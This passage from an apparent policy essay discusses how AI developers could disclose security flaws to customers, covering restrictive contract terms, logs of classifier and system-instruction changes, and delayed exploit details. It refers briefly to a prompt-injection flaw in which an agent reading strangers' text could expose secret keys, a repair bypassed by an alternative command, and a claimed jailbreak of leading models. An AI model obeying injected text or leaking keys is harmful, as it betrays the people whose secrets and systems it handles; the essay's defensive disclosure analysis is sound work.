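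Contracts could fill the gap, but standard terms often restrict the customer instead. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either prohibit benchmarking or ban competing products in terms broad enough that they might cover it. A customer who wants to test whether a reported attack works on its own product may first have to check whether the contract allows it. A large customer could negotiate a clause requiring notice of security flaws within a few days, but a school probably couldn't.

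Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log every change to the classifiers, system instructions and other parts around a model within a fixed time. A complete log would help with investigating past problems, but developers may change these parts so often that customers stop reading it. Security changes would therefore need a separate label.

### Does warning everyone help attackers?

Any message that reaches thousands of customers will also reach attackers. Microsoft usually waits 30 days after announcing a patch before it adds details of how to exploit the flaw, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft*. Customers learn immediately that they need to update, but attackers have to work out those details themselves.

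This approach would have suited the flaw Guan described. A warning in November 2025 would have prompted some attackers to look for projects with vulnerable agents, but the general weakness was already well known, and the useful advice would have revealed very little. That advice was to keep secret keys away from any agent that reads strangers' text and to give the agent only the tools its job requires. Cutting permissions was also the better defence because, as Guan notes, Anthropic's repair blocked one command when another could do the same thing.

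There is less reason to give broad notice of a flaw when customers can't act on it, as with Pliny's claim to have jailbroken every leading model. In that case, the developer could first tell only the cloud hosts, which can add their own filters, and tell everyone else after fixing the flaw.

Developers of hosted models could also write directly to just the customers at risk, because they can usually see which accounts use which version. The maintainers of curl can't do this because they have no list of its users. Customers who resell the model would still have to pass the warning on to their own customers, so the school would hear of the flaw only if the software firm told it.
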